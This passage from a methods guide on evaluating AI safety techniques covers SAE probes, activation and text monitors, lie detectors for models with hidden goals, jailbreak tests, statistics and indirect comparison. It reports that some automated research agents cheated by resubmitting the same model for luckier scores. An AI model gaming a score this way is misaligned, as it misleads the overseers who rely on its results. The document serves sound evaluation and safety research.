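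Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength independently for every method and every concept, and they plot the distribution of the selected strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen are therefore mistaken when they write that Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all features, and when they present their own separate choice for each feature as a correction. They did choose strengths more carefully in their rebuttal, basing each choice on 15 answers instead of five.

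The rebuttal therefore gives good reason to think that the original scores understated SAEs. It doesn't establish a tie with LoRA, and the only rival that Jørgensen and Hansen re-ran did better than the SAE. They say prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the model was trained to follow prompts. But developers who use the model already benefit from that training, so prompting still belongs in the comparison, even though we should expect it to do well. Jørgensen and Hansen seem to agree about products, since they describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is more useful for research.

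### The same operation can favour one method

How SAEs were treated also affected a comparison of probes. An SAE probe uses the activity of a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling AI-written text from human text. For the baseline on raw activations, they tried five methods with ten settings each.

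Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the available methods would help someone who trains every method, keeps whichever does best on validation examples, and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They also did not help on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

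Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own probes read only the last token of a text, while the Anthropic probes used each feature's highest value across all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes this extra information, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use all the tokens too, with a learned weighting that picks out the relevant ones.

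The Anthropic researchers included a baseline that used raw activations, and they processed it the same way as the SAE features, by taking the highest value of each activation across the tokens. This operation suits SAE features, because each is supposed to represent one concept, but it works poorly on raw activations, whose individual numbers usually have no such meaning. Equal treatment therefore means giving each method a suitable way to use the same information, even if the operations differ.

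Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that more work on SAE probes might change their result. Another group had found that SAE probes did better on safety-related data after several modifications, but had compared them only with probes that read a single token. *GateWatch* (2026) presents a system that builds monitors from SAE features, and acknowledges that such probes do not consistently beat ordinary ones. It argues instead that people can inspect the monitors and that they run fast, and it includes a stress test of 1,000 probes running alongside a model. To test that claim, evaluations should compare the speed and readability of monitors with similar accuracy.

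### Monitors that read activations and monitors that read text

Methods for monitoring AI agents can differ by design in the information they use. A text monitor is a language model that reads what an agent has done and judges whether the actions look suspicious. A probe uses the agent's activations, which a text monitor doesn't have access to.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on agents that carried out computer tasks. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to pursue a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each step, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and the probe scored how deceptive the agent's activations looked after each. The text monitors rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. The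 best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors, which cost far more to run.

The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its written reasoning or standing instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this limit because they expect future models' reasoning to become harder to monitor. They acknowledge that monitors with access to the reasoning are the most powerful. Their result therefore applies to text monitors without that access, and a company that can still read its agents' reasoning has a stronger type of monitor to compare against.

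The probe may also have had an advantage that it would lack in practice. The agent had read the instruction to pursue the hidden task, and its activations may have reflected that text. An agent that had acquired a secret aim in training would have no such instruction in its context. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight model organisms with trained-in secrets, and the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of them. But a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit the lie and to deny it, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

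Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are among the strongest text monitors, but they did worse than the best openly available ones because their providers blocked many of the requests. That is a drawback for an outside customer, but it is weak evidence of how well those models would monitor agents inside the companies that own them. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem with models that refused to classify dangerous conversations. Instead of asking for an answer, they measured which of two continuations each model gave a higher probability, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes.

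A testbed can also favour whichever method its builders used to check it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 model organisms that lie about a hidden behaviour. The researchers read the models' written reasoning to check that the models knew they were lying. A language-model judge that also read the reasoning scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy, while the other three detectors (two probes and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities) scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues point out that their checking procedure partly explains the judge's lead, because it selected for lies that show in the reasoning.

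### Fix the tuning budget

Evaluators should decide before the main runs how much tuning each method will get, and apply the same limit to the simple baselines. The easiest limit is a number of configurations to try, like the ten that Kantamneni and colleagues allowed. But ten tries search one hyperparameter much more thoroughly than eight, and their comparison included methods with one and methods with eight. Evaluators learn more by plotting each method's best validation score against the number of configurations tried, and continuing until the curves flatten.

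Suppose technique A has failure rates of 28%, 21% and 20% after 1, 10 and 50 tuning tries, while a prompt has rates of 40%, 24% and 20%. If A's inventors tune it 50 times and write only one prompt, they will report 20% against 40%. With 50 tries each, the methods tie. A does need fewer tries to work fairly well, which could matter to a developer with little time. For both methods, the evaluator has to choose the settings on cases that are not in the final test.

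Default settings are not a safe substitute for tuning. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained with the default prompts from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of questions about known facts. That is worse than guessing, so almost any new probe would beat this baseline.

Before tuning a published rival, the evaluator should first try to reproduce its published result. A failure may reveal a fault in the evaluator's set-up or in the original. Cooney and colleagues re-ran a deception probe whose inventors had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. They found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and with the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

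### Match access and count its cost

A results table should list what each method could see or use: labelled examples, activations, written reasoning, the model's parameters, and samples from the setting where the system will run. Comparing methods with the same access shows which uses its information best. A second comparison gives each method all the access its intended user would have. The two rankings may differ because real access depends on the user. An outside auditor can often read only a model's text, while the company that runs the model can read everything.

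McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by training them on samples from the kinds of conversation in the test, and the improved probes beat every monitor that relied on a prompt alone. The prompted monitors had received no such samples. The gain shows that a few of these samples are valuable to a probe, but a fair ranking would also require putting some in the monitors' prompts.

Methods can have equal access without all having to perform the same task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different systems could recognise harmful answers. Two of the systems had learned only to rewrite harmful answers, so they did not reliably reply "yes" or "no". To include them, the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever the rewritten version differed enough from the original. The two systems' scores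 depend partly on that conversion, so a low score might not mean that a system rewrites badly.

Costs need the same care, because a method's cost and availability depend on who uses it. A probe costs the company that runs the model almost nothing. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), checking every exchange with a language model as capable as the monitored one can double the cost. But someone who uses the model through a provider's interface usually can't get the activations a probe needs. The same paper warns that probes are fragile when conversations differ from those in training, so the comparison should also include the cost of collecting new examples and retraining.

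When a method is trained once and then reused, the comparison also depends on how many concepts it serves. An SAE takes a lot of computing to train but then serves for thousands of concepts. For the supervised methods, Wu and colleagues estimate that 144 training examples for one concept cost about 0.8 cents, so examples for 16,000 concepts would cost roughly $130. SAEs are hard to defend on price alone when the developer already knows the concept, but they are easier to justify when the developer wants to find concepts that nobody has listed.

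If one method costs much more than another, the evaluator can fix a budget and find the best way to spend it. McKenzie and colleagues did this with probes and language-model monitors. The probe scored every conversation, and the monitor read only those whose probe scores were closest to the middle, where the probe was least certain. For those conversations, the researchers averaged the two scores. Across a range of budgets, this combination did better than either method alone for the same money.

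### Compare whole trade-off curves

Most techniques have a setting that makes them stricter or milder, such as a filter's alarm threshold or the strength of steering. Changing it changes both the failure rate and the loss of capability. A *trade-off curve* plots these two against each other across many settings. Wu and colleagues drew such curves for steering. Stronger steering always made answers follow the instruction less well, and ReFT-r1 included the target concept better than the other steering methods at every level of instruction-following.

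The next table gives two filters' invented failure rates at different settings.

| Harmless requests refused | Failure rate with A | Failure rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 20% |
| 3% | 18% | 17% |
| 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% |

If A's default setting refuses 5% of harmless requests and B's refuses 1%, a test at default settings might show failure rates of 9% for A and 20% for B, making A look more than twice as good. But a developer who can accept refusing only 1% of harmless requests should choose B. A is better only for products that can tolerate refusing somewhat more than 3%. A single comparison, even at equal refusal rates, would not show that the better method depends on the refusal rate a product can tolerate.

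AUROC can hide differences between methods because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no developer would use. In the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probe and the best text monitor had AUROCs about one point apart. But at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps on one large model. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, the best text monitor did better at that false-alarm rate.

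Training methods often produce a single finished model with nothing to adjust, but an evaluator can still train several versions, with more or less safety data, and plot each as a point. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can report the loss of capability and the failure rate separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares four common methods on several measures, using copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, led on safety, while DPO and KTO, which learns from answers marked simply as good or bad, led on factual accuracy. The researchers counted harmful questions answered and harmless questions refused separately, so a method couldn't look safe just by refusing more.

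When a decision needs one number, the evaluator should set a limit on capability loss, based on the product's needs, before seeing any results. They should then tune every method to stay within that limit and compare the failure rates. Any other way of combining the measures also involves a choice about their relative importance. The harmonic mean in AxBench, for instance, gives fluency the same weight as the concept, but a developer trying to stop a dangerous behaviour might accept clumsier sentences.

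## Allow for noise and for picking the best result

Luck can decide a ranking even when every method gets equal tuning and information. A test covers a limited number of cases, a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and judges make mistakes. This noise doesn't do much harm when a technique is far better than nothing, but it matters a lot when two good techniques differ by a few points, and it favours whoever tried the most variants.

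### How many cases a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out the number of cases before running anything. By convention, a test should have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good methods, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size that matters. The second figure is the test's *power*. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on separate sets of cases, each method needs

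*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* sets out the general formula, and putting in the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), gives this version.

The invented technique A cuts failures from 60% to 20%. Telling those two rates apart takes about 20 cases per method (7.84 × 0.40 / 0.16). Telling A from a rival with a 15% failure rate takes about 900 per method (7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025), because the gap is an eighth as large and the formula divides by its square. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly more elaborate formula that gives 23 and 906.

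| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases per method |
|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 20 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 |
| 20% and 19% | 24,600 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

The last two rows show that as techniques improve and failure rates fall, it takes more cases to detect a further halving. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, enough to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% only about 15% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight test suites for how much evidence a result with no failures would provide. It found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

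Many studies can detect only large effects. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents, had about 252 results per model and condition, and the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 10 to 13 points. That is enough to show that a technique works better than no technique, but it would miss most differences between techniques that perform similarly.

### Run every method on the same cases

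Running both methods on the same cases avoids the risk that one happens to get an easier set. Only the cases that one method gets right and the other gets wrong then help show which is better. *McNemar's test* compares the number of cases that only the first method got wrong with the number that only the second got wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it to compare ten safety filters on the same 1,445 prompts.

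Suppose A fails on 20% of cases and B on 15%, divided as follows:

| | B fails | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 12% | 8% |
| A succeeds | 3% | 77% |

If *b* is the share of cases where only A fails and *c* the share where only B fails, the number of cases needed is

*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

Here that is 7.84 × 0.1075 / 0.0025, or about 340 cases. Running both methods on all of them takes 680 runs, compared with 1,800 if each method had its own set of cases. The saving depends on how often the methods fail together. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only 3% of cases and the formula would give 900 again. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of stacking safeguards, but they also reduce the number of runs needed to compare them.

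Pairing often cuts the variance of the difference by about half. The formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this reduction when two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and derived a rule of thumb that implies a similar reduction.

Averaging several answers to each prompt also helps, because it reduces the variation in the model's own output. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if they are tested on separate problems. The threshold is 8 points if they are tested on the same problems, and between 2 and 4 if their answers are also averaged. Miller advises against reducing the variation by making the model always give its most likely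 answer, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

Extra answers to the same prompt do not count as extra cases, and neither do rewordings of it. A jailbreak test might turn 50 harmful requests into 500 prompts by disguising each one in 10 ways. A model that refuses a request in one disguise will probably refuse it in others, so these prompts provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an average score. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related prompts as a unit.

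### Repeat the training as well

If the technique is a training method, more test cases solve only part of the problem. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces a somewhat different model each time. A test with thousands of cases can measure one of those models precisely and still be a poor guide to the next one.

Suppose the failure rates of a method and its rival each vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the evaluator trains each method once, this noise alone gives the difference in failure rates a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a true gap of 5 points could easily disappear or reverse in the results. Detecting that gap with 80% power takes 7.84 × 2 × 3² / 5², or about six training runs of each method, even with unlimited test cases. In practice it takes a few more, because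 the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs.

Whether repeated training runs are necessary depends on the claim. A developer who has trained one filter and will ship that exact copy only needs to know how it performs, so one run is enough. Repeats are necessary when a researcher says that one recipe beats another, because that claim is about models nobody has trained yet.

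### Noise in language-model safety tests

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, looked for noise at each stage of a typical jailbreak test.

The first problem is small datasets. Most of the common ones have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers test on a subset of only 40 or 50. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

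The second is inconsistent set-ups. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied details such as the conversation format, the characters allowed in the string and the numerical precision of the model. Across settings a researcher might reasonably choose, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the standing instructions that Meta recommends lowered it to 47%. On an older Llama model, failing to account for one invisible whitespace token cut the success rate from 91% to 63%. A published defence may therefore appear to beat a rival by 10 points because of a formatting choice.

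The third is the judge. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judge models score the same 5.27 million outputs, from 10 attacks on 25 models. One judge was stricter overall, which would be harmless if it were equally strict with every method, but the gap between the judges depended on what they were judging, by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Adding more cases doesn't reduce this error.

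Their case study concerns OpenAI's claim that its o1 model both refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones than existing models. They estimated the scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good.

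| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, model as judge (313 prompts) | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Harmful requests refused, people as judges (same prompts) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests answered (250 prompts) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The judge model underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by 4.5, which made a negligible difference appear highly significant. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall conclusion is still sound, because it is also based on larger internal tests.

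Their own analysis is probably a little too pessimistic, because they had only the totals and so treated the two models as if each had answered separate prompts. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang's rule of thumb suggests, the *p*-value for harmless requests would fall to about 0.03, but the one for harmful requests with human judges would still be about 0.2.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking around 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence, to see whether the judge still works on it. They also acknowledge that small datasets make research faster and are good enough when an effect is large. For example, 20 cases are enough to tell 60% from 20%, according to the sample-size formula.

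### The best of many looks better than it is

A judge's mistakes accumulate when an attacker gets many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful. An attack that makes 60 attempts per request, and counts as successful if any attempt works, would appear to succeed on about 45% of requests even if it never worked. Picking the best-scoring method out of many similarly inflates its score.

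If 150 methods are equally good and a test measures each with standard error *s*, the best score will on average be about 2.6*s* better than that method's true level, because some methods get lucky. For example, if every method truly fails in 20% of cases and the test uses 500 separate cases for each, *s* is about 1.8 points, so the winner will appear to fail in only about 15%. That 5-point advantage is entirely luck, yet it is as large as the difference that takes 900 cases per method to establish between two rivals.

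The bias grows slowly with the number of methods, from about 1.5*s* for the best of 10 to about 3.2*s* for the best of 1,000. Running all the methods on the same cases reduces it, because an unusually easy set of cases then raises every score instead of favoring one method. The bias is also smaller when some methods really are much better than the rest, although the top score still tends to be too high.

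Testing every pair of methods also makes false differences more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ significantly in 19% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, known as the *Bonferroni correction*, brought this down to about 4%. Among six real models on 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs looked significantly different, and 3 still did after the correction. The ten safety filters mentioned above make 45 pairs, which gives even more chances for a false difference.

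A correction like this guards against false claims of a difference, but it leaves the winner's score inflated. To get an unbiased score, the evaluator has to retest the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it. If the winner is a training method, it's even better to rerun the training as well.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the August 2026 Anthropic study described earlier, shows how these problems affect a comparison between AI and human researchers. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for safety training methods to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes,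 received a score and tried again.

A method's score is the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each type of failure. The best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

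For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and trained it three times with different random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%.

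Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If the agents' methods were no better than the best human idea, picking the best score could by itself produce their lead on jailbreaks only if the typical error in a score were more than 20 points. On sycophancy, where the agents closed 26% and the best human idea 12%, an error of about 5 points would be enough. Chen and colleagues also varied the agents' working conditions on sycophancy, running each condition once. The results ranged from 17% to 29%, but repeating a condition changed the result by more than the gaps between conditions.

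Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none was among the methods reported in the study.

The researchers used two further tests to guard against selection bias. The first was a set of benchmarks, one per failure, that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so the scores for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. The second test was Petri, the audit described earlier, in which a judge rates each model's behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The researchers did not use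 the audit to choose methods, and the chosen methods still did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, which is good evidence that the gains are real.

The audit also suggests that the top of the leaderboard is partly luck, at least for deception. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a limit on how safe these small models can become, and say that four methods on each of two failures are too few to decide.

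One check for capability loss used too few questions to detect moderate harm. A method failed only if the whole confidence interval for its score lay below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but not a smaller loss.

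The main results have no separate baseline that runs a published method as its inventors described it. The agents did read a survey of published work before starting, and many of their methods are variations on that work. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed one known approach, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents may well have improved on the originals, but the leaderboard can't show by how much. The audits in the main results also compare the winners only with untrained models, so the evidence that the winners beat the human ideas comes from the benchmark scores, which are subject to selection bias. A direct comparison would give the human researchers and the published methods the same number of scored attempts as the agents, and then audit the best result from each.

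One experiment does include a comparison with the existing method. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over 60 hours closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. These figures come from the Petri audit, which was the score the agents were trying to improve in this experiment. The 65% is therefore the best of many noisy results, and the released model's true lead is probably somewhat larger than 7 points.

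## Compare techniques that were never tested together

Often nobody has run the comparison a developer needs. One paper tests technique A on one model, another tests technique B on a different model, and neither tests both. Medicine often has the same gap, because trials cost a lot and new drugs keep arriving. Medical statisticians estimate the missing result from the separate studies, a method called *indirect comparison*, and have checked how often these estimates agree with head-to-head trials.

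### Subtract one effect from the other

In an invented example, two papers each report results from 200 cases with a technique and 200 without it. In the first, technique A lowers a model's failure rate from 60% to 20%. In the second, technique B lowers another model's rate from 30% to 10%.

B's model failed half as often as A's to begin with, so comparing 20% with 10% is partly a comparison of the two models and doesn't show that B is twice as good. Bucher and colleagues (1997), in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*, criticised the same mistake in medicine, where reviewers pool the treated patients from each set of trials and ignore the control groups. They considered this no better than comparing observational data.

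Their alternative, the *adjusted indirect comparison*, measures each technique's effect inside its own study, against a comparator that both studies share, and then subtracts one effect from the other. Dias and Caldwell (2018), in *Network meta-analysis explained*, use the heights of three friends as an analogy. If Ben is 7 cm taller than Anne and Charles is 10 cm taller than Anne, then Charles is 3 cm taller than Ben, even if the two men have never stood side by side. Writing *d* for an effect and U for the untreated model,

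*d*(A against B) = *d*(A against U) − *d*(B against U).

Both effects on the right have sampling error. The two studies used separate cases, so the errors are independent and their variances add:

Var(A against B) = Var(A against U) + Var(B against U).

In Dias and Caldwell's worked example, one drug lowers a score such as pain by 4 points more than the comparator (standard error 0.5), and another lowers it by 2.3 points more than the same comparator (standard error 0.45). The first drug is therefore better by 1.7 points, with a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.45²), or 0.67, and a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.0.

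### Why it takes four times as many cases

Suppose an evaluator can afford *N* runs in total, and each result has variance σ². The average of *n* results then has variance σ²/*n*. A head-to-head comparison gives each technique *N*/2 runs, so the difference between them has variance

2 × σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*.

An indirect comparison has to split the same runs four ways, between A, A's untreated model, B and B's untreated model. Each group gets *N*/4 runs, and each study's effect has variance 2 × σ²/(*N*/4) = 8σ²/*N*. Adding the two gives

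16σ²/*N*,

which is four times the variance of the direct test. Telling a 20% failure rate from a 15% one took about 1,800 runs in a direct test on separate cases, so an indirect test would need roughly 7,200.

This matters less when large studies already exist, since reading them uses no computing. More cases also reduce this kind of error, but they don't remove differences between the studies.

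### The answer depends on the scale

The subtraction requires a scale for measuring each effect, and the answer for the invented studies is different on each of the usual scales. These are the difference between failure rates, the ratio of failure rates, and the *odds ratio*. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so 120 failures in 200 cases give odds of 120/80, or 1.5. A technique's odds ratio is the odds of failure with it divided by the odds without it.

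| Scale | A against untreated | B against untreated | A against B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in failure rates | 40 points lower | 20 points lower | A removes 20 points more (8 to 32) |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 (0.57 to 1.74) |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.32 to 1.31) |

A is clearly better than B on the difference, equal on the ratio, and somewhat better on the odds ratio, though that last interval still allows for B being better.

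The odds-ratio row works as follows. A takes the odds from 1.5 to 40/160, or 0.25, which is an odds ratio of 0.167. B takes them from 60/140 to 20/180, an odds ratio of 0.259. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.64. Division becomes subtraction once the evaluator takes logarithms, and the variance of a log odds ratio is the sum of one over each of the four counts:

- for A, 1/40 + 1/160 + 1/120 + 1/80 = 0.052
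- for B, 1/20 + 1/180 + 1/60 + 1/140 = 0.079

The total is 0.131, so the standard error is 0.36. Going 1.96 standard errors on either side of log 0.64 and converting back gives 0.32 to 1.31.

Each scale makes a different assumption about what B would have done on A's model, which started at 60%. If B always removes 20 points, it would have left 40%. If it always removes two thirds of failures, it would have left 20%, the same as A. If it always multiplies the odds of failure by 0.26, it would have left 28%. Nobody ran B on that model, so the data can't show which assumption is right.

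Some scales have known faults. A's effect can't be constant on the difference scale, because removing 40 points would take B's model from 30% to −10%. On the ratio scale, A and B tie when the evaluator counts failures, but A wins when the evaluator counts safe responses in the same data. A doubles the share of safe responses, from 40% to 80%, while B raises it from 70% to 90%, a factor of only 1.29. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because counting safe responses instead of failures just inverts it.

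Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, used odds ratios for their large study of medical trials partly because odds ratios vary less from trial to trial than the other two measures. That is a mild reason to make them the default. How a technique works can sometimes suggest a better choice. A filter that reads only text and misses a fixed share of harmful answers would multiply any model's failure rate by that share, so the ratio of failure rates would be the natural measure. How a training method works doesn't indicate which measure to use, so the evaluator would have to try the method on several models with different starting failure rates and see which measure changes least. If the winner depends on the measure and there is no reason to prefer one measure, the indirect comparison is inconclusive.

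### What the studies have to share

The subtraction is valid only if the two studies are alike, on average, in all *effect modifiers*, the factors that change the size of an effect. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviewers, calls this condition *transitivity*.

The studies can differ in some ways. Both groups in a controlled trial have the same mix of patients, so whatever makes patients healthier or sicker overall affects both groups. According to Jansen and Naci (2013), in *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?*, only effect modifiers, which change how well a treatment works, can bias the subtraction. They give the example of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that tend to cut deaths by a larger proportion in people with a history of coronary disease. A statin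 would look better in a trial with many such people than in a trial with few.

The same bias can occur between two AI studies even when their untreated models fail at the same rate. Suppose A and B each stop 80% of the failures caused by plain harmful requests and 20% of those caused by jailbreaks. The untreated model fails on half of each kind. A's inventors test it on 70% plain requests and 30% jailbreaks, and B's inventors use the reverse.

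| | Untreated model | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| A's study (70% plain, 30% jailbreaks) | 50% | 19% |
| B's study (30% plain, 70% jailbreaks) | 50% | 31% |

A looks far better on every scale, and the matching 50% doesn't reveal the problem, but the mix of cases explains the whole gap. If both papers had reported results for plain requests and jailbreaks separately, a reader could easily have seen this.

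The shared comparator also has to be the same in both studies. Chaimani and colleagues imagine one set of trials that compares dietary advice from a doctor and a dietitian, and another that compares advice from a nurse and a dietitian. If patients see the dietitian weekly in one set and monthly in the other, an indirect comparison of the doctor and the nurse may be invalid. Similarly, "the untreated model" may mean a raw model in one paper and a chat model with months of safety training in another.

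Before comparing techniques indirectly, it helps to check whether one test could have included them all. Chaimani and colleagues give the example of one chemotherapy used only for stage II cancer and two others used only for stage I. No patient would be eligible for all three, so an indirect comparison between them makes little sense. The same may be true of a probe that needs a model's activations and a prompt designed for a model available only through a company's interface.

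### Networks and closed loops

With more techniques and more studies, evaluators can draw a network in which each technique is a point and each direct comparison is a line. *Network meta-analysis* estimates all the effects at once, using both the direct lines and the indirect routes between points. Dias and Caldwell point out that ten treatments make 45 pairs and 41 make 820, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical. Evaluators only need to estimate one fewer effect than the number of techniques, and they can calculate the rest by subtraction.

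A set of single-method evaluations forms a star, the simplest network, in which every study compares one technique with the same comparator and no two techniques are tested together. *Incorporating multiple interventions in meta-analysis* (O'Regan, Ghement and colleagues, 2009) estimated the effects in seven medical reviews, with 51 possible comparisons, both by simple subtraction and with a full network model. The two methods mostly agreed, especially in stars, so someone with half a dozen papers can do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

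In a star, A and B have never been in the same test, so there is no direct result to check the indirect one against, and the evaluator can only look for differences in known effect modifiers. A study that compares A with B turns the star into a *closed loop*, where the direct and indirect comparisons should give the same answer. If they don't, the evidence is *inconsistent*, and either the studies differ in some effect modifier or one of them is biased.

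Suppose a third team runs A and B on one model, with 200 separate cases each, and the failure rate is 18% with both. The direct odds ratio is 1.00, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.67, while the indirect one was 0.64. The ratio of direct to indirect is 1.56, and because the variances add again, its interval is 0.65 to 3.7. That interval includes 1, which would mean perfect agreement, so the test finds no significant inconsistency. But the data are also compatible with a direct odds ratio nearly four times the indirect one. Tests for inconsistency usually have low power, and Chaimani and colleagues warn reviewers not to treat a non-significant result as proof of agreement.

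If the evaluator accepts that the two routes estimate the same thing, they can combine them by taking a weighted average of the log odds ratios. Each weight is one over the variance, so the direct study counts for about two thirds and the indirect evidence for one third. The combined odds ratio is 0.86, with an interval of 0.57 to 1.30. The direct study has twice the weight with half as many runs (400 against 800), so each of its runs counts four times as much, the same factor as before.

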